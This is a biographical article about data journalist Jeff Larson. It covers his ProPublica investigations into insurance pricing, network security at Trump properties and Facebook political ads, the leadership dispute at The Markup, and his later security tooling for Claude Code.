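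The company said that its prices reflected local costs and competition, and that tutors usually lived in the same areas as their students. It called any difference in impact "incidental" and correctly pointed out that the same prices also disproportionately affected journalists, Democrats and people who work in finance. ProPublica did not accuse the company of intending the result, and reported that such pricing was generally legal. American law forbids some unintentional racial disparities in housing and employment, but those rules did not apply to tutoring prices.

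### Car insurance premiums and what insurers paid out

In April 2017 ProPublica and the magazine Consumer Reports published a much larger study, of car insurance prices. Drivers in minority neighborhoods had long paid more, and insurers said this was because those neighborhoods had more accidents. Data & Society, a research institute where Mattu was a fellow, lists Angwin, Larson, Lauren Kirchner and Mattu as the study's authors. St. Louis Public Radio reported that the study took nearly a year and a half.

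To test the insurers' answer, the team needed to know what they paid out in each ZIP code. It sent records requests to all 50 states and Washington, D.C., and only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas supplied figures. A commercial data company provided 30 million price quotes. ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* sets out the comparison:

1. The team fixed the driver, so that only the place would vary. She was a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents, who drove a 2016 Toyota Camry. The team looked only at liability insurance, which pays for injuries and damage to other people.
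2. It measured each ZIP code's risk by its average loss, which is the money all insurers paid out on liability claims divided by the number of insured cars.
3. For each insurer, it fitted one curve of premium against average loss for minority ZIP codes and another for the rest. A minority ZIP code was more than half nonwhite in Illinois and Missouri and more than two-thirds in Texas. California's definition also took account of income and uninsured drivers.
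4. It divided the average premium on the first curve by the average on the second, using only ZIP codes with high losses. A ratio of 1.10 meant that the insurer charged 10 percent more in minority areas with similar payouts.

| State | Insurers compared | Ratio of about 1.10 or more | Where the gap appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 34 | 33 | At every level of risk |
| Missouri | 25 | 21 | In the riskiest ZIP codes |
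| Texas | 18 | 9 | In the riskiest ZIP codes |
| California | 21 | 8 | In the riskiest ZIP codes |

These counts treat subsidiaries as separate insurers. The eight in California belonged to just three groups: USAA, Nationwide and Liberty Mutual.

ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas* opened with two Geico customers in Chicago. Otis Nash, a security guard with a second job in pest control, paid $190.69 a month to insure a Honda Civic, while Ryan Hedges, an advertising executive in a whiter neighborhood, paid $54.67 for an Audi. Nash paid about three and a half times as much, though the article said "almost four times as much." The men differed in age and coverage, so the quotes for the standard driver make a fairer comparison. Geico charged her $409 a year for liability insurance in Nash's ZIP code and $338 in Hedges's, or 21 percent more,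 although insurers had paid out 20 percent less per car where Nash lived.

Illinois had the widest gaps, but most of them shrink or disappear within Chicago. State Farm Mutual's ratio was 1.19 for Illinois and 0.995 for Chicago. To protect black neighborhoods, lawmakers passed a 1972 law that requires each company to charge a single price for bodily-injury coverage throughout the city. ProPublica found that many insurers charged high prices everywhere in Chicago, which has a third of the state's minority neighborhoods. Part of the Illinois disparity is therefore a difference between Chicago and the rest of the state.

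Insurers and regulators criticized the method. James Lynch, chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, a trade group, said insurers don't collect information on race. He also called the report "Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible" in a critique, and ProPublica and Consumer Reports replied in Carrier Management (2017). USAA attributed higher prices to congestion and car theft. But accidents caused by congestion would already appear in the payouts, and liability insurance doesn't cover theft of the policyholder's own car.

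California's insurance department made a stronger objection, that one company's losses in a ZIP code may differ greatly from the industry average. ProPublica answered that such differences were unlikely to produce higher prices for minority areas so consistently. It had also found a filing that disclosed Nationwide's own losses. With those figures, the gap at Nationwide's subsidiary Allied grew from 14 to 21 percent. This is good evidence about Allied, but the filing also supports the department's objection. The correlation between Nationwide's losses and the state's was only 0.43, so the state figures accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the company's own.

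Chance could also explain some of the gap. In a ZIP code with few insured cars, a handful of bad accidents can push up the average loss, and an insurer would be right not to raise prices much on that evidence. Sparsely populated ZIP codes tend to be whiter, which could help explain why premiums in Missouri, Texas and California rose with losses in minority areas but stayed about level in whiter ones. ProPublica acknowledged that many of its curves fit poorly and took this as a sign that premiums had little to do with risk, but the curves would fit just as poorly if the loss figures were a noisy measure of risk.

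California had adjusted its loss figures for small populations, and it was also where regulators checked the finding. In *Commissioner Jones Follow Up Letter 5-24-17* (2017), Public Advocates welcomed an investigation by the state's insurance commissioner but complained that it was being conducted in private. State law let insurers group neighboring ZIP codes with too few claims and price them together. According to ProPublica's *California Regulators Require Auto Insurers To Adjust Rates*, the state's insurance department concluded that companies had applied this rule incorrectly and required Nationwide and USAA to change their rates. Six of the eight California companies with large gaps belonged to those two groups. In *California Department of Insurance Says It Has Corrected Overcharges* (2017), Consumer Watchdog said it knew of no other state that had investigated.

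### Network security at Trump properties

A month after the insurance study, the team tested the security of places where President Donald Trump spent weekends and met foreign leaders. In *Any half-decent hacker could break into Mar-a-Lago*, Larson, Mattu and Angwin (2017) described taking a motorboat and an antenna to within about 800 feet of Trump's Florida club. Mattu was by then at Gizmodo, which published the story with ProPublica.

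They detected three wireless networks at Mar-a-Lago that used an outdated form of encryption, which an FBI agent had publicly broken in 2005. The club's website also had an unencrypted login page for a database that appeared to contain information about members and their families. The golf club in Bedminster, New Jersey, had two networks without passwords, and the golf club in Sterling, Virginia, had two openly accessible printers. Trump's Washington hotel was running server software that was almost 13 years old.

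The reporters wrote that they could have broken into the Mar-a-Lago networks in less than five minutes but refrained. In Washington, they did join two of the hotel's guest networks without being guests.

For comparison, ProPublica used the rules of the military agency that secures the White House and the presidential retreat at Camp David. That agency forbids printers that outsiders can connect to, for example. The military spent $64 million in 2016 maintaining the networks at those two sites, while Mar-a-Lago budgeted $442,931 for security of every kind. The Trump Organization said that it followed "cybersecurity best practices" and would not discuss specific measures.

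One security executive told the reporters that the networks "have to be crawling with foreign intruders," but the reporters had found only weaknesses. Another expert called the setup typical of hotels. The reporters also did not know whether Trump used these networks, since he traveled with his own secure equipment. ProPublica reported afterward that two dozen House members had asked the White House counsel to intervene.

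### Collecting political ads from Facebook users

During the 2016 election, Facebook showed political ads only to the audiences that advertisers chose, so reporters could not check most of them. In The Markup's *Facebook vs. Independent Research* (2021), Angwin recalls drinking beer with Larson at a data journalism conference in Hamburg when she thought of asking Facebook users to share the ads they saw. In September 2017 their team released the Political Ad Collector, a browser extension that volunteers installed. Nieman Lab's *ProPublica's Facebook-monitoring political ad tool (which Facebook fought) is alive again* (2019) credits the launch announcement to Angwin and Larson.

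The extension copied each ad's text, links and picture, along with Facebook's explanation of why the user saw it, which might mention age, location or interests. ProPublica's *How It Works* says the extension did not collect users' names, Facebook ID numbers or lists of friends.

Software then had to pick out the political ads. ProPublica's *How We Are Monitoring Political Ads on Facebook* explains that the team used a naive Bayes classifier, a method long used to catch spam. The classifier learns how often each word occurs in political and nonpolitical texts, then combines the evidence from all the words in a new ad:

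odds that the ad is political = starting odds × (how common each word is in political texts ÷ how common it is in other texts), multiplied over all the words

Suppose one ad in ten is political, so the starting odds are 1 to 9. If an ad contains "candidate," which is ten times as common in political texts as in others, and "taxes," which is six times as common, the odds become 60 to 9, a probability of 87 percent. The method is "naive" because it treats the words as independent, although "candidate" and "taxes" often occur together. The team trained the classifier on posts by parties, candidates and issue groups, and on posts by big stores and other companies. Volunteers then voted on whether ads were political, and their votes helped keep the classifier current as new groups and subjects appeared.

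The first trial took place during Germany's parliamentary election that September, with three German news organizations recruiting volunteers. It collected about 800 political ads, which Pacific Standard's *Facebook's Political Ad Problem Spreads to Europe* called a "minuscule fraction" of the total. Nine came from Greenwatch, an advertiser of unknown origin that attacked the Green party. According to Benton Institute's *Facebook Allowed Questionable Ads in German Election Despite Warnings*, Greenwatch deleted its website and Facebook page after the vote, leaving only the copies that the tool had saved.

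By January 2019, more than 16,000 people had taken part and the database held over 100,000 political ads. The volunteers were not representative of Facebook users. During the 2018 midterm campaign, Merrill, who worked on the tool's code, noticed that it was receiving more ads from Democrats and progressive groups than from Republicans and conservative groups. The database could show that an ad had run and often whom it targeted, but not how common such ads were.

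### Who wrote the stories on discriminatory ads

Larson was not an author of the best-known stories about discriminatory advertising on Facebook, although he and Angwin often get joint credit for exposing it, including from Schmidt and in The Markup's founding announcement (2018). Angwin and Parris reported in *Facebook Is Letting Advertisers Exclude Users by Race* (2016) that advertisers could hide ads from black and Hispanic users. Angwin, Varner and Tobin revealed in *Facebook enabled advertisers to reach 'Jew haters'* (2017) that the company had offered antisemitic audience categories. The Markup reported in *Facebook Got Rid of Racial Ad Categories. Or Did It?* (2021) that Facebook removed its racial targeting categories in 2020, after years of criticism from researchers and journalists.

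Larson had a larger part in a December 2017 investigation of job ads, though he isn't in the main byline there either. In *Dozens of Companies Are Using Facebook to Exclude Older Workers*, Angwin, Scheiber and Tobin (2017) found the ads in data from the Political Ad Collector. Verizon had aimed one at people aged 25 to 36, and UPS had aimed another at people aged 18 to 24. Larson's author page lists ProPublica's companion display, *These Are the Job Ads You Can't See on Facebook*. ABA Journal reported that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission later found "reasonable cause" to conclude that seven employers had broken civil rights law by excluding women, older workers or both.

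Facebook's *This Time, ProPublica, We Disagree* defended age targeting in recruitment as "an accepted industry practice" and said ProPublica could identify the ads only because of Facebook's own "why am I seeing this ad?" button. In January 2019, nine months after Larson left ProPublica, Facebook stopped browser extensions from opening that explanation automatically. ProPublica's *Facebook Blocks Ad Transparency Tools* quotes the company as saying the change was routine and protected users' information. Facebook offered its own archive of political ads as an alternative, but it left out important targeting details. ProPublica also found four groups that month whose political ads were missing from the archive.

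The Globe and Mail in Canada got the tool working again that June and used it to cover a federal election. Quartz, a business news site, ran it next, followed by researchers at New York University, who developed it into Ad Observer. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' personal accounts, saying the project violated users' privacy, but it did not block the extension. Google's extension store still lists Ad Observer, with about 2,000 users.

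## The Markup, his departure and his work since 2019

Larson and Angwin left ProPublica in April 2018 to start a newsroom. According to Nieman Lab, they planned a New York nonprofit that would cover technology's effects on society, start hiring that fall and open in early 2019. Angwin said they had discussed building it inside ProPublica, but the 20-person newsroom she wanted would have been a significant commitment. She also thought it improper to raise money for it while she worked for another nonprofit, so they quit without any funding. "Jeff and I just figured we'll try this," she said, adding that they hoped somebody would hire them if it failed.

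Angwin recruited a third founder, Sue Gardner, who had run the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation's website and then, from 2007 to 2014, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that operates Wikipedia. Gardner became executive director, Angwin editor in chief and Larson managing editor. Angwin later wrote bitterly in a letter that Gardner had joined and then made the top job a condition of staying. The Columbia Journalism Review printed the letter in full in *The Markup ousts editor in chief Julia Angwin, prompting resignations* (2019).

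The Markup announced its backers on September 23, 2018. Craigslist founder Craig Newmark gave $20 million, the Knight Foundation gave $2 million, and other philanthropies gave about $1 million. Angwin expected the money to last about four years, and she ruled out advertising, corporate money and government money. The Org credits Larson with a "pivotal role" in the fundraising. In her letter, Angwin told Newmark that he had pledged the money on the reputation of her own journalism, while The New York Times' *Julia Angwin Is Out as Editor of New Tech Watchdog Site* (2019) attributed the pledge to the reputation she and Larson had built together.

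### What Larson wanted it to do

Larson explained his plans in *The Markup: AMA with Jeff Larson* (2018), a question-and-answer session for a European Journalism Centre newsletter. The site would publish one investigation a month and smaller stories every day, and mostly leave breaking news to larger organizations. The daily stories would explain technology to "ordinary folks," because technology was already influencing who got a job, housing or healthcare. In his Brown Institute talk, *Jeff Larson introduces The Markup*, he added elections, prices and prison to the list.

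He told the newsletter's readers that the scientific method had inspired his earlier investigations with Angwin. Each time, he said, they had checked a hypothesis against the data "and it panned out." That description is incomplete, because the method also has to deal with hypotheses that fail. Angwin described it more carefully in her interview with Schmidt, saying that reporters should collect evidence for and against a hypothesis and then describe the evidence's limitations.

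When a reader asked about his most challenging story, Larson declined to tell "war stories," saying that what was hard for him probably wasn't hard for someone else on the team. He said he was proudest of the car insurance study. He advised other data journalists to ask who is being harmed. Reporters routinely did this when they covered schools or courts, he said, but rarely when they used data to cover technology.

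In the launch announcement, he promised that The Markup would "hold the powerful to account, raise the cost of bad behavior, and spur reforms." The site's mission statement used nearly the same words. Seven months later, the founders were publicly disputing whether The Markup was a newsroom or an advocacy campaign.

### The dismissal of Julia Angwin

The trouble began soon after Gardner arrived, she told CJR for *Here's what happened inside The Markup* (2019). Gardner wanted Angwin to take a Myers-Briggs personality test as a team-building exercise, show more enthusiasm for meetings and travel to fewer conferences. Angwin was away for almost a month of the first year. She admitted meetings were "not my favorite thing" but considered promoting The Markup at conferences part of her job.

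According to Gardner, Angwin had hired three of the seven people she was supposed to hire by December 2018. Gardner also said that Angwin had little interest in design, technical infrastructure or revenue and was leaving much of that work to Larson. Gardner and Larson told CJR that his relationship with Angwin was deteriorating as well. In January, according to Gardner's notes, Angwin asked her to communicate only by email.

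They also fought over a contract. Angwin said Gardner had promised her one protecting her position as editor in chief but never signed it. Gardner said she had offered Angwin a contract and a lawyer to help negotiate it, but that Angwin eventually asked for three years' salary if dismissed for any reason. Angwin said a disagreement over her job description had caused the delay.

Gardner told the Times that discussions about a different role for Angwin had started in December. Angwin told the paper that nobody had ever offered her one. This contradicts her own letter, in which she wrote that Gardner asked her on March 29, 2019, to step down and become a columnist, and that she refused.

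On Monday, April 22, Angwin sent the letter to Newmark and asked him to intervene. All seven members of the editorial staff wrote in her support. That evening Gardner dismissed her by email, writing that she had "lost confidence" in Angwin's ability to do the job. Larson told the staff in a message and took over Angwin's job. The change didn't need board approval because The Markup had no formal governing board yet.

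Larson and Gardner held a staff meeting the next day. Afterward Jon Keegan, Lauren Kirchner, Surya Mattu, Adrianne Jeffries and Leon Yin resigned, leaving two of the seven. Kirchner and Mattu had co-written "Machine Bias" with Larson. Larson tweeted that he was "humbled and excited" to be editor, according to a CNN report carried by WRAL TechWire.

On April 24, six funders, including Newmark and the Knight, Ford and MacArthur foundations, said they were taking steps to "reassess our support" (TheWrap, 2019). More than 145 journalists and researchers had signed a letter backing Angwin.

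### Advocacy or management?

In her letter, Angwin accused Gardner of wanting The Markup to be a "cause" rather than a "publication." She wrote that Gardner rated job candidates more highly if they were negative about technology companies, had removed investigative journalism from the site's statement of editorial purpose, and had urged her to run headlines such as "Facebook is a dumpster fire." The letter doesn't mention Larson.

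Gardner denied that the mission had changed. She told the Times that the headline had come up only hypothetically, in a conversation about whether the site would ever use such language. She said she asked candidates about technology partly to find out how informed they were, and denied treating negative views as good or bad. She was a little less categorical with CJR, where she complained that much technology reporting was "puffery" and said she had been checking for skepticism.

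Larson took Gardner's side. In a post on Medium that Mediagazer (2019) quoted, he denied that they intended to run anything other than "a rigorous, fact-checked news outlet." He also repeated his launch promise about raising the cost of bad behavior, as proof that nothing had changed. The promise was indeed old, and Angwin had been editor in chief when The Markup first published it. But a promise to "spur reforms" is close enough to advocacy that each side could interpret it as supporting its own position.

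Gardner gave CJR her meeting notes and the spreadsheet on which she had ranked potential hires, and the Times obtained Angwin's letter. The notes are Gardner's own record of the quarrel. The spreadsheet is more useful because both women agreed that it covered candidates' attitudes toward the industry. Gardner said it also covered their experience and other criteria. The two disagreed about whether candidates scored higher for being hostile to the industry, and CJR did not report whether they did.

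Larson gave a different explanation for the dismissal. In a post quoted at length in Roush (2019), *New Markup editor Larson*, he wrote that The Markup had expected to have an editorial staff of 24 by its planned launch in early 2019 but had fallen "far, far behind." In April, he said, it still had no stories ready to publish and no process for developing them. He wrote that neither he nor Angwin had run a newsroom at that level, and that he had "jumped at the opportunity" to get management coaching while she "refused" it and wanted no feedback.

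Larson told CJR that he had taken more than a dozen coaching sessions. Angwin told CJR that she had read several of the management books Gardner recommended and had started corresponding with a coach in December. She denied refusing performance reviews and said Gardner had given her a list of failures instead of constructive feedback.

The staff disputed Larson's description of Angwin, their editor. In a joint statement, they said she had "kept us on track for launch" and ran efficient meetings, and that reporting was underway. Keegan told CJR that "Jeff's description did not jibe with our experience" and that nobody had lobbied the staff to quit.

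The staff were talking about a launch in July and Larson about the original one in early 2019, so their accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Markup had clearly missed the first date, and its seven editorial employees were far short of 24, so Larson's figures support his claim that the project was late. They don't show that Angwin was mainly to blame, since Larson was the managing editor and shared responsibility for getting the newsroom ready. The dismissal also made the staff shortage much worse. Larson told the Times that he had "multiple other hires in motion" and hoped to avoid a further delay.

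On May 24, Newmark tweeted that Gardner and Larson were "no longer with the Markup," according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Angwin in talks to return to The Markup* (Roush, 2019). Both declined to comment, and Newmark did not say in the tweet whether they had resigned or been removed. Larson had been editor in chief for about a month, and the site had not yet launched.

The Markup (2019) announced on August 6 that Angwin was back as editor in chief, with Nabiha Syed, a media lawyer from BuzzFeed, as president. Both would report to an independent board. All five journalists who had resigned were on the new staff list. The Markup now expected to start publishing by the end of the year, but it missed that date too.

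The Markup launched on February 25, 2020, with a newsroom of 19, according to Nieman Lab's *Big tech is watching you. Who's watching big tech?* (2020). Its main story at launch was an investigation of an algorithm that the insurer Allstate had used to adjust customers' prices. Consumer Reports co-published the investigation and had earlier co-published the insurance study Larson was proudest of. The Markup later became part of CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers California.

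### Medical images without passwords

Larson's byline was back at ProPublica four months after he left The Markup. On September 17, 2019, Gillum, Kao and Larson (2019) reported that medical images and health data belonging to more than 5 million patients in the United States, and millions more elsewhere, were open to anyone on the internet. Working together, ProPublica and the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk identified 187 servers that clinics and their contractors use to store and retrieve X-rays, MRIs and CT scans. In some cases, anyone could view the files with free software or an ordinary web browser.

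Some servers displayed patients' names, and others gave access to the results of heart scans, according to Radiology Business' *Unprotected*. A few patients' Social Security numbers were also exposed. "It's not even hacking," security executive Jackie Singh told the reporters. "It's walking into an open door." Cooper Quintin, a researcher at the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, warned that people could use medical information to shame or blackmail patients, according to Axios' *Millions of medical images are susceptible to hacks* (2019).

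One of the companies was Offsite Image, in Denver, which told customers on its website, "Your data is safe and secure with us." Boing Boing (2019) quoted the article's account of ProPublica's exchange with the company, which had left more than 340,000 records of people and animals exposed. Its technology consultant, Matthew Nelms, first insisted that nobody could see patient records without a password. He called back a day later to say that the servers had been accessible and that he had fixed them. Nelms said the company had never known this was possible.

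The reporters had found a weakness but no proof of a break-in, as at Trump's properties. This time, however, they had counted the servers and the patients, and Nelms's second call confirmed their findings at Offsite Image.

Larson was the third of three authors, and the byline doesn't show which part of the work he did. His ProPublica author page has the story first and lists him as a reporter there, but gives no dates for a second period on the staff.

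### From software engineer to Yahoo's security team

Larson then moved into engineering. He became a senior software engineer at Turntide Technologies, which makes electric motors, and then a senior security engineer at Verizon Media, which owned Yahoo and AOL. This order comes from the speaker biography published with his talk *Measurable cyber security culture*. He gave the talk at IMPACT (2021), an online conference held on July 23, 2021, so he worked at Turntide at some point in the two years before that. The biography mentions ProPublica, *The Nation* and his selection as a Pulitzer finalist, but not The Markup.

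At Verizon Media he belonged to the Paranoids, as the company calls its security team. His talk was about getting employees to behave more safely, and its summary sets out a method:

1. Find the behaviors that would break an attacker's "kill chain," the series of steps an attack needs in order to succeed. If an attack starts with a stolen password, for example, an employee who uses a password manager may stop it at the first step.
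2. Choose measures of those behaviors that come from real attacks, and share the results openly.
3. Use security training to explain why the behaviors matter.

Like his earlier work, this starts with deciding what to count. According to the summary, "security at its core is a feeling," a strange premise for someone who had just written about Offsite Image. Nelms felt secure because he didn't know the servers were open. The second step of Larson's method is a better guide, because a measure based on real attacks can show that people are in danger when they feel safe.

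Verizon Media later took the name Yahoo, according to a note on Yahoo's *The Paranoids* (2021), so Larson didn't have to change employers to work there. He became a director, but his exact title is unclear. The heading of his profile on The Org is "Director, Proactive Engineering, Paranoids," while the text below it says he is "currently" Director of Cyber Experience. The second title has better support because an editor's note at Mediabistro also gives it, but the heading could be newer than the text. Neither page is dated, so neither can confirm that Larson still works at Yahoo.

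### Tools for AI-written code

Larson has made no known public statement on AI policy or the risks of AI since 2019, but he has published software that deals with one practical risk, insecure code written by an AI model. The GitHub profile of thejefflarson, a name Larson used on Twitter when he was at ProPublica, features two of these projects. Ziplock is a sandbox, or restricted environment, for Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent. Soundcheck is a plug-in that has the agent check its own work for security flaws.

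Soundcheck consists of 45 sets of instructions called skills, each with a short description of when to use it. Each skill covers one kind of flaw. For example, if Claude is writing a database query that includes text typed by a user, it should recognize the description of an "injection" flaw, in which an attacker types commands instead of ordinary text. Claude then loads the full instructions, rewrites the query, explains the problem and returns to its task. Another skill covers programs that let a language model make consequential decisions without human review, which was also a concern with COMPAS. That category comes from a standard list by OWASP, a software security nonprofit, so it is weak evidence of Larson's own opinions.

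According to its documentation, thejefflarson's *Soundcheck*, the plug-in works "reliably." In the main test, Claude reviewed 130 deliberately flawed pieces of code, once with Soundcheck and once with only a general instruction to act as a security reviewer. A separate call to Claude scored the reviews against a checklist. The mid-sized model, Sonnet, satisfied the whole checklist 90 percent of the time with the plug-in and 58 percent without it. For the cheaper Haiku, the figures were 77 and 40 percent.

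Those are large differences, but the project wrote both the plug-in and the test, which could favor the flaws its developers had in mind, as they acknowledge in the documentation. On 104 samples from academic researchers, Claude found and fixed every flaw with or without Soundcheck. In a third test, on 13 files from OWASP's practice programs, Claude with Soundcheck fully fixed 12, but the documentation includes no result for Claude alone. The evidence for the claimed advantage therefore comes from the project's own examples. Few people seem to have tried the automated version that checks proposed code changes on GitHub. In June 2026, devops-actions (2026), a site that tracks such tools, counted 11 repositories using it.
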